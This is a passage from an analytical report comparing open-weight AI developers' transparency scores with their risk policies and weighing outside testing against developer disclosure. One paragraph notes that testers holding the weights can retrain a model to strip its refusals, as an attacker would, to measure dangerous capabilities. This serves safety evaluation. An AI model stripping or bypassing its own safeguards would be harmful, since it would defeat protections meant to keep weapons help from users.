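None of the three systems scores developers on how well they document severe risks, so none can show on its own whether companies that release weights are more open about risk. White and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that a model card cover risks and mitigations. Developers must publish test results, but these can be about speed or accuracy, so a model could reach the highest class without anyone having tested whether it helps with weapons. None of the six components of the Openness Index concerns risk either. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that safety can be a good reason to withhold information, and doesn't claim that a higher score is always better.

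Combining the Openness Index with ratings of companies' written risk policies gives at least a rough comparison:

| Developer and model | Licence for weights (0–3) | Pre-training data (0–3) | SaferAI, December 2025 | METR's nine elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | 3 | 3 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Nvidia, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 2 | 2 | 16% | 5 |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 21% | 9 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 0 | 33% | 9 |

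The three companies with both kinds of rating rank in exactly opposite orders on training data and risk policy. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because three companies would rank in reverse order one time in six by chance, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Meta also cover their closed models. But the table does not support the idea that a company that shares its data will also have a good plan for severe risks.

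Nvidia is the most worrying case because its models are no longer minor, yet the strictest passages of its framework apply only to frontier models, which the company says it isn't developing. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) called the 550-billion-parameter model the most intelligent American open-weight model. It scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, compared with 39 for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

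IBM is the best evidence that a company can release weights and also be open about risk. It earned 16 of the 17 risk points for a model that anyone can download, even though it lacks a safety framework. Granite's risks are probably also low. Granite 4.2 8B scored 5 on the current version of the same index, half the median for open models of similar size, so IBM may have had little embarrassing to disclose.

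None of the scorecards on disclosure or risk covers Ai2, the most open of these developers, so they can't be used to judge how open it is about risk. The missing scores also aren't evidence of how carefully Ai2 tests Olmo.

### Outside testing as a substitute for disclosure

Defenders of open release can reply that an open model needs less disclosure because outsiders can test it themselves. White and colleagues list auditing by many independent people as an advantage of open models. Meta made a similar argument to the FMTI team when it left others to measure how much computing power Llama 4 needs to produce an answer.

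The argument is strongest for dangerous abilities. Someone who tests a closed model through a company's servers has to get past its refusals and filters, and if the model scores poorly, that may only mean that the filters worked. With the weights, a tester can train the refusals away, as an attacker would, and see what the model can do without them. Other researchers can repeat the test on exactly the same model. If the developer has also published the training data, as Ai2 has, they can search it for hazardous material and check whether it contains the test questions.

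This is a real advantage, but none of the FMTI's 17 risk points directly reflects it. A company's own account of its safety tests is less trustworthy than results that anyone can reproduce. Independent testing is cheap for a small model such as Granite, with 8 billion parameters, because its weights, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a single good graphics card.

Larger models need more hardware to test. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights take up about 1.6 terabytes at the same precision, so a tester would need at least 21 of the 80-gigabyte chips on which Meta trained Llama 4. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the number of chips needed, but may also change how the model behaves. Retraining the model to remove its refusals takes even more memory, and a serious test for biological weapons needs specialists as well as computers. Even when outsiders have the right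 to run these tests, they may not find anyone to pay for them.

Outsiders also can't check much of what a developer claims from the weights alone. White and colleagues consider even their lowest class, which includes the weights, a technical report and test results, insufficient for confirming all of a developer's claims. That requires the testing code and data in the next class. Of the five open developers in the FMTI, only IBM published enough for others to repeat its risk tests.

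A more basic problem is timing, because outsiders can usually start testing only after the weights are public, when the developer can't take them back. If testers discover six months later that the model gives substantial help with a weapon, they can warn people and perhaps influence the next release. A developer that publishes its own results before release, or gives outside testers early access, lets others object in time to affect that release.

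Outsiders also can't learn from the weights how the developer decided to release them. Two companies could release identical models even if one tested for biological risks, found a problem and went ahead anyway, while the other never ran the test. Outsiders would get the same results from both models, but a regulator or a customer deciding whether to trust the next model would want to know which company it came from. Meta says it tested Llama 4 for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it didn't publish the figures. Anyone can now measure those abilities, but the measurements won't show what Meta knew when it released the weights.
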